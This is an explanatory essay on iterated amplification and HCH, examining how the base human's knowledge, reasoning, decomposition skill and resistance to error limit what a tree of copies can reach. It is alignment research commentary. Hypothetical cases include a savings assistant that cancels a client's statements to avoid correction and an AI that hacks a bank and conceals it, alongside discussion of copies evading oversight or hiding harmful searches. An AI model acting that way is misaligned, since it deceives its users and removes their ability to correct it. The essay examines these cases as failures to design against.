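# How the Capability of the Base Human Limits Iterated Amplification and HCH

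## Amplification, HCH and the human at the base

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that no person can do, or even judge, unaided. Paul Christiano developed it in blog posts from 2016 onward and then worked on it at OpenAI. A human answers a hard question with the help of many copies of a weaker question-answering system, and a new system learns to reproduce those answers. The new system then becomes the helper for the next round. A person directs every round, so the choice of person matters. The idealised version, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), consists entirely of copies of that person.

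Machine-learning systems need a training signal, such as examples to copy or scores for their attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) begins with the problems with the usual signals. Developers can score a system on an easily specified proxy for the real goal, such as clicks instead of usefulness, but this may lead to poor performance or unwanted behaviour. People can also demonstrate the task and judge attempts at it, but only until the task becomes too complicated for them to evaluate. Iterated amplification tries to extend this second approach by building the signal for a hard problem out of solutions to easier ones. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei described this as indirect human supervision.

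A system that copies people stays close to the range of known human behaviour, which makes it fairly safe but also keeps it from getting much better than the people it copies. The hope is that amplification can remove this limit without losing the safety.

### One round

In Christiano's illustration, a person asks a weak question-answerer, A, whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble, and A replies that it doesn't know. The person then has a time limit (eight hours in a serious version, twenty seconds here) and may ask A anything else. The person asks how to quantify water-solubility, and A answers that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Asked about each substance, A answers that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and two kilograms of sugar. The person divides one figure by the other and answers that sugar is about six times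 more soluble. Christiano writes A⁺ for this whole procedure, the person plus the calls to A, and A⁺ can answer a question that A could not. Amplification means answering a question by combining the answers of many copies of a weaker question-answerer.

A supplied a definition and two numbers. The person saw that a comparison needs a common measure, chose three questions in a sensible order and did the division. If the person had asked which of the two dissolves faster, A might have answered correctly and the conclusion would still have been worthless. The example is also an easy case, because A could supply each missing fact in answer to one question. It gives no reason to think that a hard proof can be divided into simpler questions as neatly.

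A⁺ is slow. If the person spends an hour and calls A thousands of times, one answer takes thousands of times more work than a single call. The second half of the round, distillation, therefore trains a faster model to reproduce what the amplified system does. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Alex Zhu wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists three parts of this training. The model learns to predict the amplified system's answers. It also learns by reinforcement, with the amplified system helping to set the rewards. Finally, testers look for situations that would lead it to work against its operators, so that training can address those too. Zhu describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back, so the new model is stronger than A but much weaker than A⁺.

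Iterated amplification resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to guide a long search through possible moves, trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected, and then searched again with the better network. Its search was a fixed algorithm, but in iterated amplification a person takes the place of the search and decides, question by question, what to ask next.

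### Many rounds

Suppose the goal is a superhuman personal assistant. A first model, A[0], learns to do the job roughly as the human overseer H would. H then gives one copy of A[0] the scheduling, another the lunch order and a third the client's budget, and combines the results into better decisions than H could make alone in the same time. A second model, A[1], learns to make those decisions quickly. H then works with copies of A[1], and the process repeats. The helpers improve each round, but H remains the same person with the same hour or day to think.

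What can such a chain reach? Christiano's argument starts from the worst possible helper, one that returns nothing whatever the question. Write ∅ for this helper, and F for the amplification procedure, that is, the rule by which H makes use of a helper. Then:

∅⁺ = F(H, ∅)

∅⁺⁺ = F(H, ∅⁺) = F(H, F(H, ∅))

∅⁺⁺⁺ = F(H, F(H, F(H, ∅)))

The first line is H working alone, since ∅ contributes nothing. The second is H with helpers who are each H working alone. However many lines one adds, H is the only thing on the right-hand side with any content. The compute these lines require grows exponentially, but they stay easy to write down. Under what Christiano calls simple ergodicity assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which further amplification does not change. No computer could run Ω, but H and the amplification procedure essentially determine it.

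The argument has two conditions. First, H must include the person and every tool the person has apart from A, such as a handbook or a calculator. If the salt-and-sugar chain had started from ∅, the figure of 360 grams would have had to come from a copy's memory or from a book that a copy opened. Second, a distilled model must never be better than the system it learned from. A language model that has absorbed a large part of the internet before the first round does not start from ∅ and may well hold facts that H lacks, so the reduction to H is only approximate for such a model.

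Under those conditions, the argument implies that if Ω can't do something, no number of rounds will do it. Christiano adds that arranging copies of H to cooperate on a task is easier than designing an amplification procedure that converges on the same arrangement. So if no arrangement of copies can do a task, iterated amplification can't do it either.

### HCH, weak and strong

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, gives the usual formulation of this limit. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems.

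Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on splitting up tasks, gives an example in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. H is a worker with fifteen minutes, and the question is 351 × 5019. The top copy of H hands 300 × 5019 to another copy and the remaining pieces to others, then adds up their answers. Each answer arrives instantly from the asker's point of view, because otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the top copy's fifteen minutes. HCH is the case in which the number of copies has no bound. There is a different HCH for each choice of person and time limit, so the HCH of a bright sixteen-year-old with an hour differs from the HCH of a professional mathematician with a day.

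Readers of Christiano's post asked almost at once how the recursion ends. If Hugh responds to every question by asking the machine, the recursion never ends and no copy does any work. The reply in the comments was that Hugh should answer what he can and split the rest into simpler questions. A commenter called cousin_it raised a worse case, in which HCH returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. That would also satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition has more than one solution unless every chain of questions comes to an end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. Whether the definition picks out a single solution therefore depends on how Hugh handles questions.

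In weak HCH, only questions go down the tree and only answers come up, and each copy is gone once it has answered. Weak HCH can't even sort a list of a million items because, as Ought points out, the list is too long to pass to the first copy. Strong HCH adds a shared memory and lasting conversations, in which a copy can return to an earlier helper with a follow-up question. It also adds pointers, which are labels that stand for a piece of data or another copy, and which a copy can forward without looking at what they stand for. Meta-execution, the form of amplification that Christiano came to prefer, relies on pointers still more heavily. Christiano's later writing uses "HCH" for the strong version, while many of his readers mean the weak one, which makes old disagreements about what HCH can do hard to follow.

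There are formal results on both versions. Evan Hubinger argued in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) that training towards weak HCH can reach every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input. His earlier proof reached only PSPACE, the problems that need no more than a polynomial amount of memory. Given pointers that nobody can tamper with, amplification reaches every problem that a computer can solve at all. The proofs make the generous assumptions that the human can solve any polynomial-time problem and that training finds the exact optimum. For a human like that, passing only questions and answers is much less of a handicap than it looks, but the proofs don't cover a tired person with fifteen minutes.

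### What the scheme promises

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the aim as letting people build AI assistants of any power that only try to help their operators and can compete with unaligned AI, meaning AI built without assurance that it is trying to help. In practice, if a known learning method would produce a capable system with no such assurance, iterated amplification should produce an equally capable system that is trying to help. Christiano does not claim that this system will outperform the unaligned one or solve every problem a human can solve. It may still misread an instruction or cause a catastrophe by mistake. Zhu also excludes centuries' worth of philosophical progress and the prevention of nuclear war from the agenda's aims.

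A trained model's abilities are limited by both the overseeing system and the learning method. Christiano describes them as roughly the intersection of what the system can do and what the method can learn. The second limit is explicit in his original post, which defines versions of HCH that someone could build. One of these, HCHᴾ, is a prediction algorithm P's guess at what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Such a system can't be more capable than P. He didn't know whether it would be as capable, but his intuition was that a version trained to maximise a human's evaluation probably could match its underlying learner and that the predictive version probably couldn't.

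A limited base human, H, breaks the promise only if the tree's maximum capability is below what the learner could have reached by less careful methods. That threshold rises as learners get stronger, so an H who was good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

The trained model doesn't have to think like a tree of people. Distillation produces an ordinary neural network, and the training rewards certain answers without requiring the network to reach them by splitting questions and delegating. The process most resembles HCH during amplification, when copies of the current model share out a task under H's direction. HCH is still a useful picture of the target, because each round trains the model towards what H would conclude with the present helpers, and the argument from ∅ shows where those targets are heading. HCH is a better guide to failure than to success,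 because the scheme can't learn to do a task that copies of H can't manage together, but even when they can manage it, distillation may fail or need too many resources.

### What "a capable human" covers

The capability of the base human, H, includes at least four things, and a person can have plenty of one and little of another. People who argue about H often treat these as one, describing H only as smarter or less smart.

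Knowledge is the information H already has or can look up in the time allowed, such as the two solubility figures. Reasoning power is how much one copy of H can take in and work out within the time limit. Twenty seconds is enough to divide 2,000 by 360 but far too little to learn a new theory. Skill at decomposition is the ability to find subquestions whose answers are enough to answer the original question, and it was the main thing the person in the salt-and-sugar example contributed.

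The base human's resistance to error and corruption also matters. Ought observes that in a recursive scheme, a mistake by the top copy makes the whole answer wrong, and a wrong answer from a lower copy can do the same if the copies who use it are careless. The more calls there are, the more likely at least one goes wrong. Corruption is worse than error. It happens when an input, perhaps a weirdly compelling argument, makes a copy stop trying to help. This risk depends heavily on how much text an overseer may read at once.

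In the comments on HCH, cousin_it described to Christiano a ten-level tree in which each person has one day to think and can pass ten questions to the next level, and asked for the hardest problem it could solve. Fully used, the tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, or some three million years of thought in day-long pieces. Christiano replied, "Depends on the human." He guessed that it was in the ballpark of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies had pointers, and admitted that most people weren't so optimistic. cousin_it answered that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

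How the capability of amplification and HCH depends on the base human is an open question. A shortcoming in H might make some problems unsolvable, however many copies are added. It might only increase the computation needed, if enough slow copies can do the work of a quick one; Christiano suspects that this is true of most people above some threshold of ability. Or it might have little effect on either the range of solvable problems or the computation needed, but make it more likely that the answer is wrong or that something has corrupted the people giving it. Weaknesses in knowledge, reasoning, decomposition and resistance to error may have different effects, and the benefit of using a more capable human depends on which effect each one has.

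## Breaking questions down as the base human's main skill

Any copy in the tree can supply knowledge or arithmetic, but some copy has to decide what to ask for. This is easy to see in meta-execution, where each copy has little else to do. It sees a line or two of text, takes a few small steps and delegates the rest.

### How meta-execution works

The basic unit is a message, a short piece of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent is a copy of the base human, H, or a model that stands in for H. One of Christiano's sample messages describes a list by its first element, [green], and its remaining elements, [purple]. A copy that reads this message learns nothing about the list's contents until it follows a pointer. The message that [purple] points to can contain pointers of its own, so a tree of one-line messages can represent a whole book.

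The system creates a copy of H and shows it a one-line message with a question about what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. The state is whatever the system remembers, and the input is what it has just received, such as a user's request. The copy can follow a pointer to look at another message, create a new agent and get a pointer to it, or send an agent a message and see the reply. After taking as many of these steps as it needs, the copy replies to whoever asked. The top copy's reply determines what the whole system does.

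In the multiplication example, H read all of 351 × 5019 before splitting it, but in meta-execution H may never read the question it is helping to answer. In Ought's explanation, a copy of H is asked what action to take in a context that it sees only as a pointer. Following the pointer may reveal only that the context is a question that starts with the word [a] and continues with the words [b], and [a] in turn unfolds into a letter followed by more letters. If the copy picks an action without unfolding everything, that action suits many different contexts, so the system can reuse it. This also offers some protection, because a text that would make H malfunction if H read it whole may be harmless in pieces.

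Nothing in the scheme changes once it exists. If a copy asks agent A a question, it gets back an answer and a pointer to a new agent, A′, who remembers the exchange. A does not remember it, and the copy can go back to either agent. Similarly, a request to sort [purple] produces a new list, [black], and leaves [purple] unchanged.

This is functional programming, which Christiano favours because it reduces what H needs to know. If copies can overwrite shared data, a copy needs to know who else relies on an item before changing it. Every program has its own conventions about that, and H would have to know the right ones from the start. If the data never changes, H needs only a sense of what would be an accurate and helpful reply to the message in front of it.

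The scheme can also limit the total work. The first copy gets an allowance of, say, a billion operations, and every look and every message uses one. A copy that sends a question must give the recipient part of its own allowance, and the recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. A copy that runs out must reply at once, though the reply may just be that it needed more.

The top copy's reply is a message that may contain many pointers, and an ordinary computer has to turn it into an action by asking more questions. It asks what string the system should output, then what the string's first character is, then what that character's numerical code is, then whether the code is zero and, if not, whether it is even. Every such chain ends in a yes-or-no question, and the system asks again if it gets any other reply.

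### The largest of 1,000 numbers

Suppose a user wants to know the largest of 1,000 different numbers, and no copy may see more than two of them. The system stores the numbers as a tree, so the message [list] contains "[left half], followed by [right half]". Each half is split the same way, until each message holds a single number.

The copy at the top looks at [list] and sees two pointers, one to each half. It creates two agents, gives each of them one half, and asks for the largest number in it. Each agent returns a pointer to a number. The copy looks at both numbers and replies with the larger. The two copies below it do the same with 500 numbers each, and a copy whose list has only one number returns that number.

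This works like a knockout tournament with 1,000 entrants. Each comparison eliminates one number, so the tree makes 999 comparisons to leave one. Halving 1,000 gives 500, 250, 125 and then at most 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the tournament has ten rounds. In Christiano's accounting, a copy that splits its list uses five operations: one to look at the list, two to ask questions, and two to look at the numbers that come back. The 1,000 copies at the bottom use one each. The total is 5,995 operations out of a billion.

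The copies at the bottom do very little. The copy at the top has to understand that the largest number in the list is the larger of the two halves' maximums, that the two halves together cover the whole list, and roughly how to divide its allowance between them. It sees only the two maximums and never learns what the other 998 numbers are or what they measure.

A less thoughtful split also works, but much less well. If the list arrives as a first element followed by the rest, as in Christiano's sample message, a copy might ask a helper for the largest of the other 999 and compare the answer with the first. This still takes 999 comparisons, but in a chain 999 copies deep, where each copy waits for the one below it.

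The chain is also far more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose H picks the smaller number by mistake once in every thousand comparisons. In the tournament, the maximum takes part in at most ten comparisons, so the final answer is wrong about 1% of the time. In the chain, the maximum has to win one comparison if it is at the front of the list and 999 if it is at the back. If its position is random, the final answer is wrong about 37% of the time. The person, the error rate and the number of comparisons are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the top copy divides the work.

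The skill that matters here is choosing the subquestions, and answering them takes almost no skill. Ought points out that a copy can reduce its share of the responsibility by doing a tiny piece of the work and delegating the rest, but it still has to get the delegation right and tell the copy above how far to rely on its answer.

### When a good split requires knowing the subject

The largest-number example makes the scheme look better than it is, because nearly everyone already knows how to combine maximums. The scheme can fail if the user instead asks for the median, the number in the middle. Suppose the numbers are 1 to 9, and the top copy gives three helpers the groups 1, 2, 9 and 3, 4, 8 and 5, 6, 7. The helpers report medians of 2, 4 and 6. The top copy takes the median of those and replies 4, but the right answer is 5. The result is wrong even though every helper answered correctly,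 because medians don't combine the way maximums do.

Counts can be combined across groups, so a better top copy would guess a number, ask each helper how many entries in its group are smaller, add up the replies and adjust the guess. A careful person with no training in statistics could probably discover this by trying the first method on a small list, so general good sense about splitting questions is enough here.

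In mathematics, the right way to break a question down often isn't obvious. For example, one exercise from a university linear algebra course is to show that if T is any 7 × 7 real matrix, then T² + T + I is not nilpotent. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a matrix is nilpotent if some power of it is zero.) Someone who knows the subject notices that seven is odd, and that a real matrix of odd size always has a nonzero vector v that it only rescales, so that Tv = λv for some real number λ. Applying T² + T + I to v then multiplies it by λ² + λ + 1. This equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, which is never less than ¾, so applying the matrix repeatedly can never turn v into zero.

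The expert's subquestions are easy to delegate. One copy looks up whether a vector like v must exist, another works out what the matrix does to it, and a third checks that λ² + λ + 1 can't be zero, which needs only school algebra. A newcomer would start by asking what "nilpotent" means, get a good definition, and be hardly any closer to the proof. Deciding to look for v is most of the solution. This supports the claim that decomposition is the crucial skill, but it counts against the idea that decomposition is a general talent that a clever person can apply to an unfamiliar subject.

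Advocates of amplification answer that a copy can treat how to split the problem as one more question. It can ask for possible approaches, send each to a different helper, and let the helpers do the same with any new problems. One approach might be to ask which details of the problem nobody has used yet. A helper could then notice the number seven, and a copy with a textbook could look up what is special about odd sizes. A good general habit would have made up for a fact the newcomer lacked. But the copy suggesting the approaches is the same newcomer, and for a hard enough problem, finding the right question may be nearly as hard as answering it.

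It would also help if copies of H could revise a poor first split. Ought describes a variant in which each copy's working notes persist after it has replied. An answer can start as "I don't know", and later copies can return to the notes and make one small improvement, or pass if they see nothing to improve. When an answer changes, the system marks the notes that relied on it as out of date so that they are looked at again. H then needs to recognise a bad split, which is easier than producing a good one on the first try. But the system needs a way to choose which notes to revisit next, and Ought offers no firm rule, though it suggests that looping over all of them may be enough if efficiency doesn't matter.

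### Trained and instructed nodes

The definition of HCH allows H to prepare before answering questions. William Saunders, a researcher who has written on the safety of HCH, argues that it is a mistake to imagine H as Bob, an ordinary worker hired through Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs), who reads a question, thinks for a few minutes and asks other workers for help. The argument for trusting a tree of such workers is that Bob means well, thinks in a human way, and communicates in plain language that others can monitor. Saunders would still find it hard to trust the tree not to hand control, deliberately or by accident, to some unsafe process as it grew.

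Saunders sets out two stronger versions. In one, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions that it claims capture all human reasoning. For each question, the team specifies which subquestions to ask and writes a little computer code to combine the answers. The "human" in HCH is then a lookup in this table, and nobody does any thinking while the tree is running. In the other version, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions, and Bob studies it before he starts. The team has run many experiments with people like Bob, so it has a good idea of how he will apply the manual, and it monitors his work. Saunders describes Bob as a compressed lookup table, needed only because the real table would be too big to write down. He compares this to training people to translate any ten-word English sentence into German, when no one could list all the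 sentences.

If this is right, the base human's skill at decomposition is partly the skill of whoever wrote the manual. In the argument from ∅, the manual is one of H's tools, so a better manual raises the tree's limit. It can include instructions for Bob to halve a list when he wants its maximum, but never to combine the medians of the parts when he wants the median of the whole. It can also include a reminder to ask which details of a problem he hasn't used. Alice's team could spend years on these instructions, and each copy of Bob could use them within his fifteen minutes if he had learned them beforehand. A system can also learn from examples how to split questions, in which case Bob would not need the skill.

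Wei Dai, a persistent critic of Christiano's proposals, pointed out that part of the appeal of amplification was that a system would learn to reason in ways people endorse, without researchers having to notice and solve every problem of reasoning in advance. With the lookup table, researchers have to do that work again, and the same is true of the manual if Bob is only there to decompress it. Saunders agreed to some extent, but replied that Bob can do things a table can't, such as notice a typing error in a question and answer it anyway, and that researchers can add misspelled versions of every question and a thousand extra checks for signs of trouble to the table. A manual can also fix the meanings of words, which another reader had worried would drift as questions passed from worker to worker.

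I think Dai is right that a manual can teach only what its writers can put into words. He describes being helpful as building up a picture of the person, using it to work out what the request means, and balancing the request against the person's values and their need to stay in control. Much of this depends on background knowledge and judgment that he can't inspect. Practice with feedback might pass on some of what a manual leaves out, as it does with apprentices, and that would be a reason to train Bob as well as instruct him.

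### Splits that are competent but unsafe

Splitting a question into subquestions can produce an excellent answer to the question as posed and still do harm. Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it honestly tries to help its user, keeps the user informed and leaves the user able to correct it. He warns that a group of corrigible copies can behave incorrigibly. In his example, a copy asks "What does the user want?", gets back a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each step looks innocent, but Christiano says the copy has accidentally produced incorrigible behaviour.

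Suppose a client asks a system built this way to look after some savings. The copy that handles the first subquestion gives a fair summary, saying that the client wants good returns, dislikes large losses and hates paperwork. The copy that handles the second subquestion never deals with the client and looks for the plan that scores highest against this summary. That plan may well include cancelling the monthly statements, because they are paperwork and have prompted the client to interfere with trades that were doing well. No copy set out to deceive anyone. But the summary only approximates what the client wants, and a thorough search for the plan that best fits it will tend to find plans that protect the summary from correction.

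Dai described a case in which a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank unnoticed, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano counted this as a mistake, a failure of competence that a decent system could probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hack secret because it knew that the user would otherwise step in. In the savings example, the statements are removed for that kind of reason.

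One reader suggested that the pair of questions might be safe if the second copy's model of the user were no better than the first copy's, or if it searched less hard. Christiano disagreed, saying that even with a very good model and very mild optimisation, "It's just not a good question to be asking." He would have the copy ask what it should do, given that these values are its best guess about what this user wants. This small change in wording could change the copy's behaviour a lot. A copy that treats the values as a guess has reason to check with the user before doing anything drastic, while one that only looks for the best plan by those values does not. A copy that works backwards from the user's goals should also reject any step that prevents the user from intervening.

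That last rule is hard to follow in a tree, because a copy three levels down may receive the step as "How do we keep [process] from being interrupted?", with nothing in the message to show that the user is the one interrupting. The copy could find out by following the pointers, but only if it has learned to be suspicious of such questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, makes a similar point about neural networks. Someone who checks a network one neuron at a time learns nothing about whether the network is deceptive, because no single neuron can be deceptive and deception would lie in how the parts interact.

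Ought describes one possible safeguard, a command called "reflect", which turns the whole tree of questions and answers into an object that copies can examine. A copy could then ask whether any part of the work involved a search through more than a million options. This would catch a brute-force search but might miss a short chain of clever reasoning towards a bad plan. Ought also sees a circularity, because the check is most needed on the problems that copies struggle with most, and copies that each see a small part of a huge computation may be unable to judge the whole for the same reason that they struggle with those problems.

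Christiano accepts that being sensible isn't enough to decompose questions safely. The human also has to understand which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible, and avoid introducing them. He thinks an existing person could conceivably manage this by being paranoid enough, but realistically he expects it to go well only because he expects theoretical progress on what incorrigibility is. He also expects safe decomposition to need a larger tree for the same performance, although he hopes the extra size will barely affect the trained model.

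It isn't clear that many people could meet this requirement today. Dai and Saunders both knew the scheme well but misread Christiano's example. Dai assumed that the description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them and that the second subquestion would take this uncertainty into account, because leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake. He guessed that more than 80% of readers were confused too. Christiano agreed that the passage was confusing, and added that he did not know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible.

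Saunders's division of labour helps to some extent, because Alice's team could do the theory and Bob would only have to follow the manual. Early on, people asked where anyone would find operators other than Christiano who could split tasks well, and the answer was that Ought was collecting worked examples. Worked examples can show what a competent split looks like, but the people choosing them would need the theory that Christiano says is missing to mark a split as unsafe. Alice's team would need the same theory to write the part of the manual on unsafe splits.

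## What a tree of limited humans cannot reach

Even with a perfect manual, a tree of copies of the base human, H, might fail at something H can do alone. In 2016 Christiano proposed a precise way to describe such failures and gave examples to show what causes them.

### Reachability and obstructions

A policy is any rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a neural network or a person answering messages for a day. Christiano counts policy A as at least as good as policy B, written A ⪰ B, if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to come up in practice. He also picks a class of policies, 𝒜, that developers can run efficiently, such as all the policies a ten-layer neural network can implement.

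C is reachable from A if a chain of rounds leads from A to C, with each new policy in 𝒜 and no better than the amplified one it learned from. In symbols, C is reachable from A if

A⁺ ⪰ C, or

some B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

The goal is to reach as much of 𝒜 as possible from ∅, the helper that returns nothing. An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗 (distinct from the person H) such that amplification can't get from 𝓛 to 𝓗. That is, A⁺ ⪰ C is false for every A in 𝓛 and every C in 𝓗.

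If any policy is unreachable from ∅, there must be an obstruction. Let 𝓛 contain ∅ and everything reachable from it, and let 𝓗 contain the rest of 𝒜. Amplifying a member of 𝓛 can't match any C in 𝓗, because C would then be reachable and belong in 𝓛. Christiano wanted research to produce both an amplification method that reaches many policies and an obstruction proving that the method can't reach any more.

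Because A has to match B in every situation, one missing ability is enough to make a policy unreachable. A tree that proves theorems better than any mathematician but knows no French is not "at least as good" as a mediocre all-rounder who speaks it. Unreachable policies are therefore easy to find, but they matter only if the missing ability matters. Readers also noted that amplifying a worse policy sometimes gives a better result than amplifying a better one. The definition allows developers to go through the worse policy, but nobody has a method for finding it.

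### A random function in the brain

Christiano's clearest example of an obstruction is a person whose brain contains a random function f. The person hears a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and then gives the value of f for that string, which is 0 or 1. Each string's value was fixed in advance, as if by a separate coin flip, and the only way to find it is to ask the person.

Suppose each copy has only three seconds. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 strings of one to three digits, so fourteen copies can find all their values and record them in a table. If a user then asks for f(1011), the copies can split the string into 10 and 11 and look up both values, but those values don't help determine f(1011), which depended on a different coin. There are sixteen four-digit strings, and the chance of guessing all their values correctly is one in 65,536.

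In the general argument, each copy has N seconds. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies in 𝒜 that a computer could carry out with a lookup table of f for strings of up to N digits. Amplifying a policy A from 𝓛 requires calls to A and some work by the person. A computer with the table can reproduce the calls by assumption, and it can reproduce the person's work because nobody can hear more than N digits in N seconds. So A⁺ needs only the same table, and so does the result of any number of further rounds. Policies in 𝓛 can only guess the value of f for a string of N + 1 digits, so amplification starting from 𝓛 cannot reach a policy in 𝒜 that gives those values correctly. If each copy has a day, N is 86,400, and the shortest strings out of reach have 86,401 digits.

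Adding copies can't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how many there are. Strong HCH's shared memory can store a string of any length, but f gives an answer only if one brain hears the whole string. A lasting conversation would help only if the same brain kept going past its N seconds, which amounts to a longer time limit. Giving each copy two days would only raise the maximum length to 172,800 digits. A cleverer person would do no better, since there is nothing to work out, but a person who could take in two digits per second could handle strings twice as long.

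No real brain could store such a function, because the number of strings doubles with each added digit. The example shows that obstructions can exist, and how much they matter depends on what f encodes. If f is only random bits, any other random bits would do as well. If it encodes the person's values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because a system without f could still understand that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control and don't want their AI to fall behind its competitors, and could learn the details later. One reader objected that a fast system with a poor grasp of what counts as terrible could do catastrophic harm while people were still formally in control. Christiano's worst case is that f encodes something useful for acting effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A competitor with f could then beat any system built from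 the tree.

### A translator who can't explain how

Wei Dai's translation example replaces the random function with a real skill. A translator who has seen many English phrases alongside their French versions develops a sense of how one becomes the other. The translator can use this sense to translate a sentence, but can't list the rules behind it.

If one copy can read the whole sentence, the tree loses nothing, because that copy can translate it. In meta-execution, however, each copy sees only small pieces, for safety. Christiano accepts that this would make translations worse, and that after enough splitting the system might have no knowledge of French and only be able to suggest a dictionary.

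Dai asked how such a system could match the best machine translator, even if H were a better translator than the machine. He could think of only one method, in which copies of H would work through the machine's neural network step by step, each acting as a "human transistor" and ignoring everything they knew about either language. Christiano thought a less desperate method would probably work. The copies would turn the text into a description of its meaning and then express that meaning in French. To do this, they would ask whether a phrase is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and how people use it in a database of sentences.

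Dai asked for a demonstration on a twenty-word sentence about undisciplined schoolchildren who couldn't sit still, which he chose because it is subtly ambiguous. In Christiano's version, the top copy tries all nineteen ways of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it asks for the likely meanings of both parts and then how those meanings combine. This finds the ordinary reading, but Christiano thought that the second reading Dai had in mind would need a much deeper tree and perhaps a very large database search.

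If the method is followed literally and every part gets the same treatment, each added word triples the number of questions about phrases, which comes to about 1.2 billion for twenty words. But a twenty-word sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so copies that can save answers in a shared memory can avoid nearly all of the repetition. Shared memory doesn't restore the translator's feel for the whole sentence, though, and neither does giving each copy more time, since the limit is on what a copy may read.

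The tree loses H's fluency and relies on explicit rules about grammar and idiom, so it would do better if H knew more linguistics, but not if H were more fluent.

Dai also pointed out that machine-learning systems could already learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew, none could learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. Every policy in a chain has to belong to 𝒜, so if the tree can translate only by using a skill that the learner can't acquire, translation is unreachable, even though the learner could have learned it directly. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification. Language models can now discuss grammar and idioms fluently, so translation is a weaker example than it was in 2018, but other skills could have the same problem.

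People can sometimes use a skill in small pieces without being able to inspect it. In a related discussion, the task was to find a string of bits that passes some test, and a model had learned a shortcut that its overseer couldn't see. Saunders suggested asking the model how likely each partial string was to lead to a solution. The model could use its shortcut to answer, and the overseer could then search the most promising branch first. The objection was that some shortcuts can't be used this way. For example, a model might have learned an algorithm that produces a list of whole guesses, and a question about partial strings might not draw on it.

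Dai thinks understanding requests is partly a skill of this kind. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. A tree whose copies see only fragments could therefore take a request too literally without any copy suspecting another meaning.

### A textbook by people who have never met calculus

Christiano's other example is a very good textbook on general relativity, written by copies of someone who has one day and has never learned calculus. Perhaps no sequence of lessons could teach that person the theory in a day. If so, the copies would have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly, even though none of them understood it. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem", so his later guess that a ten-level tree might get from no calculus to general relativity looks bold.

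One commenter compared the copies to alchemists, who passed condensed insights on to the next generation but only partly overcame their short lives that way. He thought thirty minutes per copy would be far more limiting than a thirty-year career, but that a week might be enough, because a copy could spend a day or two learning what others had found and still have time to add something. Another commenter was less hopeful and imagined a scientist who needs the whole week to catch up, then vanishes and is replaced by someone who has to do the same.

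Christiano's answer is to spread the theory across the copies. One copy could handle the claim that reality satisfies condition {A}, another the claim that it satisfies {B}, and a third the claim that only one thing satisfies both, without needing to unpack either condition. He argued that anything people can formalise, including calculus, can be divided up this way. A copy who has never heard of a derivative can follow the instruction "multiply by the exponent, then lower the exponent by one" and turn x⁵ into 5x⁴. Enough copies following such rules can slowly reach the conclusions that people reach quickly by intuition.

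This is convincing for calculations but much less so for writing a textbook. A copy asked to write a sentence explaining that a falling body follows the straightest available path has to judge whether the word "straightest" will mislead a student. Other copies could act as trial readers, but each also has only a day. A trial reader could say whether page 300 is clear on its own, but not whether it makes sense to someone who has absorbed the first 299 pages.

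Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had raised calculus as a difficulty, argues more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that Christiano's answers to particular objections tend to make other difficulties worse. He can't see one consistent version of the scheme that works. Spreading a theory across many copies may be an example. If the copies accept a theory because mechanical calculations show that it predicts well, they may struggle to tell whether it only makes predictions or is carrying out some harmful search of its own. Christiano replied that such a theory would have to contain thoughts about how to subvert the system, and that the copies could guard against this if they could also split up the task of understanding those thoughts. Whether they can split up that task is the original question again, though he expects this version to be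 easier.

More copies would help with the textbook only if the theory can be divided among them, and the copies would need strong HCH's pointers and shared memory to do that. A longer time limit would remove the obstacle, since people who start without calculus learn general relativity in a few years. Using a physicist as the base human would also remove it, because no copy would have to learn the theory within its day.

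### Getting the skill back from outside

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One possible dealbreaker listed in *Prize for probable problems* is that important parts of human thinking may be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely. The largest award, $5,000, went to Dai for his points about learning corrigibility in small pieces.

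Christiano replies to the translation example that the tree can lose a skill as long as it has a good policy for using outside information, including human experts. It could consult a translator or study texts in both languages, then store what it learned in a form a model can absorb. He points out that amplification was never supposed to produce facts about the world without interacting with it.

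One participant in these discussions gave an example of how the system could improve without any change in H. The system breaks a vase because its database lacks the fact that vases are breakable, and a person gives it negative feedback. The tree works out that this fact would have led to a better decision, adds it to the database, and handles the next vase carefully.

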